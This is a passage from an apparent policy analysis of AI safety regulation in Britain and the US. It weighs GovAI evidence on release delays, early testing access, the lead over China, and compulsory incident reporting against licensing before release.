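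GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively gave regulation as the main cause of 56. Smith cites the British figure as evidence that regulation slows access. That figure supports her general point, but GovAI attributes most of the regulatory cases to data protection law, especially rules about training on personal data, and found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the lower British figure suggests that clear guidance and how a law is enforced matter as well as its text.

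This evidence is encouraging for supporters of a British safety law but far from conclusive. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the period the data cover, and the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, after that period ended. If GovAI repeated its study in 2027 and found that companies had begun to avoid Europe because of those duties, Reynolds would have a much stronger case.

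Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. GovAI's figures don't cover this risk, because they concern products on sale. A company loses customers if it leaves the British market, but it loses much less if it stops giving British testers access to models before launch. Parliament could make early access a condition of sale, though the US government might then forbid companies to comply.

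Relying on goodwill is also risky. Narayan said that keeping the institute's access in the autumn of 2026 had taken weeks of work with the laboratories and the American government. That June, American export controls had cut British users off from Fable 5, although Britain had done nothing to provoke them. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

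Opponents also argue that the United States should not act alone because it is competing with China. By Raschka's estimate of the gap in December 2026, a 30-day review of every new American model would use up about a third of the lead over the best Chinese one. If developers kept training during the reviews, each release would be about 30 days late, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. The lost lead would matter most in hacking, where defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get similar models. A duty to report incidents would barely affect the lead, because it need not delay releases.

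An international agreement would avoid many of these problems. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards a global code, and the committee wants a convention on AI safety. But President Trump opposes global regulation, so a country that waits for every major power to agree may wait a long time.

### Reporting duties without licences

A person can consistently support compulsory reporting and reject compulsory licences, because the two depend on the premises to different degrees.

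| | Reporting duty | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must know first | Which tests and incidents matter | How safe a model must be |
| Cost if models prove safe | Mainly staff time | Delayed or abandoned models |
| Likely result of a bad rule | Missing or useless reports | Safe models blocked, or dangerous ones approved |
| Opportunity for favouritism | Small | Large |
| Effect of acting alone | Companies have little reason to leave | Companies may withhold models |

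Lorica's position is close to this. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and prefers existing law for most purposes, but would support requiring laboratories to report serious incidents involving their internal models. Experts at AEI also accept mandatory transparency as a starting point.

The earlier calculation leads to the same combination. Officials who saw a 10% chance of $40 billion in yearly damage would reject licensing that cost $5 billion a year but would gladly pay a few million for reports. Officials who put the chance above 12.5% would want licences immediately, and might relax them if the reports were reassuring. The two groups' only disagreement might be about this uncertain probability. Anthropic's draft bill, which would let a judge suspend a model, is a possible compromise.

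Opponents of all regulation may reply that reporting is a first step towards licensing. They have some grounds, since Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 should not be the final chapter in American AI policy. Legislators can limit the danger by requiring a new vote before officials gain any power to block a model, and by giving the reporting duty an expiry date. Licensing without reports would be much harder to defend, because a regulator that did not know how earlier models had failed would have little basis for deciding which new ones to approve.
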